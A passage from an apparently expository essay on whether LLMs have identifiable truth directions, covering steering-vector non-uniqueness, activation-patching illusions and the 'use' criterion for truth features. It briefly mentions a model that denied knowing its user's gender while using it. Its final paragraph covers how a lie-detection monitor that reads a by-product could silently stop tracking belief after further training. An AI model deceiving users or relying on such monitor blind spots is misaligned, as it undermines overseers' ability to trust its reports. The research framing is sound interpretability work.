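Even a perfect result in the crossed test might not identify one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. For a small edit,

change in output ≈ *α* × *Jv*

where *v* is the steering vector, *α* its strength, and *J* a matrix that records how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. If another vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*, so adding *v*₀ makes no difference. The set of all such vectors is called the null space of *J*. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the later layers use only two of them. Then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) steer the model identically, although the cosine between them is only 0.41.

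Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed a steering vector for each trait, added a random vector at right angles to it, and used automatic classifiers to compare the outputs. On average, the extra vector changed the trait score by 0.12 standard deviations on Llama and 0.13 on Qwen, and by about 0.09 on both for truthfulness. They count anything below 0.2 as negligible. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average change exceeded 0.2 for sentiment on both models and for politeness on Llama.

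The proof holds only as far as the linear approximation does, and the experiments provide weaker support than they appear to. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. A short random vector would therefore have little effect even if the model used a single truth direction.

Adding random vectors as long as the steering vector did change the outputs. On Qwen, truthfulness steering moved the model's next-token scores by a distance of 113, and adding the random vector moved them by a further 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that 118 is only 0.71 times 166, the distance between the scores when steering with the trait vector and when steering with a random vector instead. But two unrelated changes at right angles, with lengths 113 and 118, would end √(113² + 118²) ≈ 163 apart, which gives about the same ratio. The trait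 scores may have stayed similar because the extra change had no consistent meaning. That would be a looser kind of equivalence than the one in the proof.

They also estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied over 200 prompts. Llama's activations varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 directions, depending on the layer. But a direction along which activations rarely vary can still affect the output when an intervention shifts them along it.

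The paper's claims about environments changed between versions. The abstract of an early version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, listed validation in multiple environments among the assumptions that would make steering vectors identifiable, along with independence, sparsity and consistency across layers. The later version reports that non-uniqueness persists when the topic or genre of the prompts changes. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test a method that uses environments to choose a vector, so this result does not refute the earlier suggestion. The results for truthfulness are hard to interpret because the two vectors already differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on the original kind of prompt, a difference Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noise in the classifier.

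New prompts can help only if they make the model use different parts of the activation. If another task depends on the third number in the example above, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) will affect it differently. For truth, adding tasks that require inference or planning would be more useful than asking for the same verdict about new topics.

### The patching illusion

Requiring one direction to work for both reading and steering would exclude many alternatives. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) steer alike, but as probes they give different scores whenever the activation's third coordinate is not zero. However, a direction can meet both requirements even if its ability to read and its ability to steer come from different sources.

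Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a toy network. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes its output as

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

which equals *x*. The number *h*₁ tracks the input but does not affect the output. The number *h*₂ is dormant: it could affect the output but is always 0. Only *h*₃ carries the signal.

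The network's activations are (1, 0, 1) on the input 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the input 5. Swapping both *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second run into the first gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Swapping in only the component along the diagonal between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal component tracks the input and controls the output perfectly, although *h*₁ and *h*₂ together normally contribute nothing to the output.

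The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John gives something to someone. The right next word is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues examined an MLP layer, a component that processes each token's vector separately. They trained a direction so that swapping along it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The figures show how much of the preference for the right name each swap removed:

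| Swap | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% |
| Whole vector passed between layers | 123.6% |
| Trained direction in that vector | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later components cannot read | 127.5% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. This loss is the sign of an illusion. The direction in the vector passed between layers kept most of its effect, and other experiments supported it.

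Researchers disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues argue that some of these cases could reveal genuine latent structure. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates in the toy network swaps the roles of the faithful and illusory directions. They consider the distinction more meaningful in real networks, because the rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

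Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, address this question by measuring the effect of each partial swap against the effect of swapping the whole activation. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, the diagonal raises the output by 4, the opposite diagonal lowers it by 4, and *h*₃ raises it by 4. These sum to 4, the effect of the whole swap. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

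Training a direction to have the largest possible effect tends to find such parts. On a film-review task, intervening along a trained direction at the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state. Most of this excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole state. To a first approximation, a difference-in-means direction produces no excess if all the pairs of inputs differ along one line and their class determines the answer.

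These results favour Marks and Tegmark's directions over the truth cones, whose training rewarded larger effects on the answer. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied swaps, so their figures do not transfer directly to adding or erasing. Marks and Tegmark also found, by swapping whole activations, evidence that the end of a statement normally influences the 13B model's verdict. In the 70B model, they found a summary of the statement at the closing punctuation for statements about cities but not for translations, which were the statements they steered. Some of the 70B model's strong response to steering may therefore have come through a route it does not normally use. Comparing the steering with whole swaps at the same tokens would help show how much.

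### Whether a truth representation must be used

Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" criterion would exclude a feature that a probe can read but the model ignores. The criterion is reasonable because we learn little about a model just by finding information in its activations, since the text of a statement already contains enough information for a well-informed reader to judge its truth. We learn more if the probe is linear, because it can do very little computation of its own, but it might still read a by-product that no later layer uses.

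The criterion is too strict if it requires the model to use the feature for its current answer. A liar's belief about a fact may not determine the words of the lie, and a model may represent many truths that are irrelevant to its current task. A more reasonable criterion requires the model to use the feature in some task where the truth matters. The model that denied knowing its user's gender but used it in a French translation would meet this criterion, though an experiment on its denials alone might not detect any use of the feature.

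A failed intervention is only weak evidence that a model doesn't use a direction. Jayabahu found that the direction that predicted truth across the widest range of settings was poor at steering answers, as did Ying and colleagues. The model may not use that direction, but it may also have used the information at an earlier layer, copied it to other tokens or had another way to produce the same answer. An edit can also be too small to change the answer, or so large that it disrupts the model's other computations.

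A monitor could detect lies just as well from a by-product that reliably tracks the model's belief as from a feature the model uses. But relying on a by-product is riskier if the model is trained further. Training that destroys a feature the model depends on will usually worsen the model's performance, while a by-product could stop tracking belief without affecting performance. The probe's developers would then notice only if they still had statements whose truth they knew.
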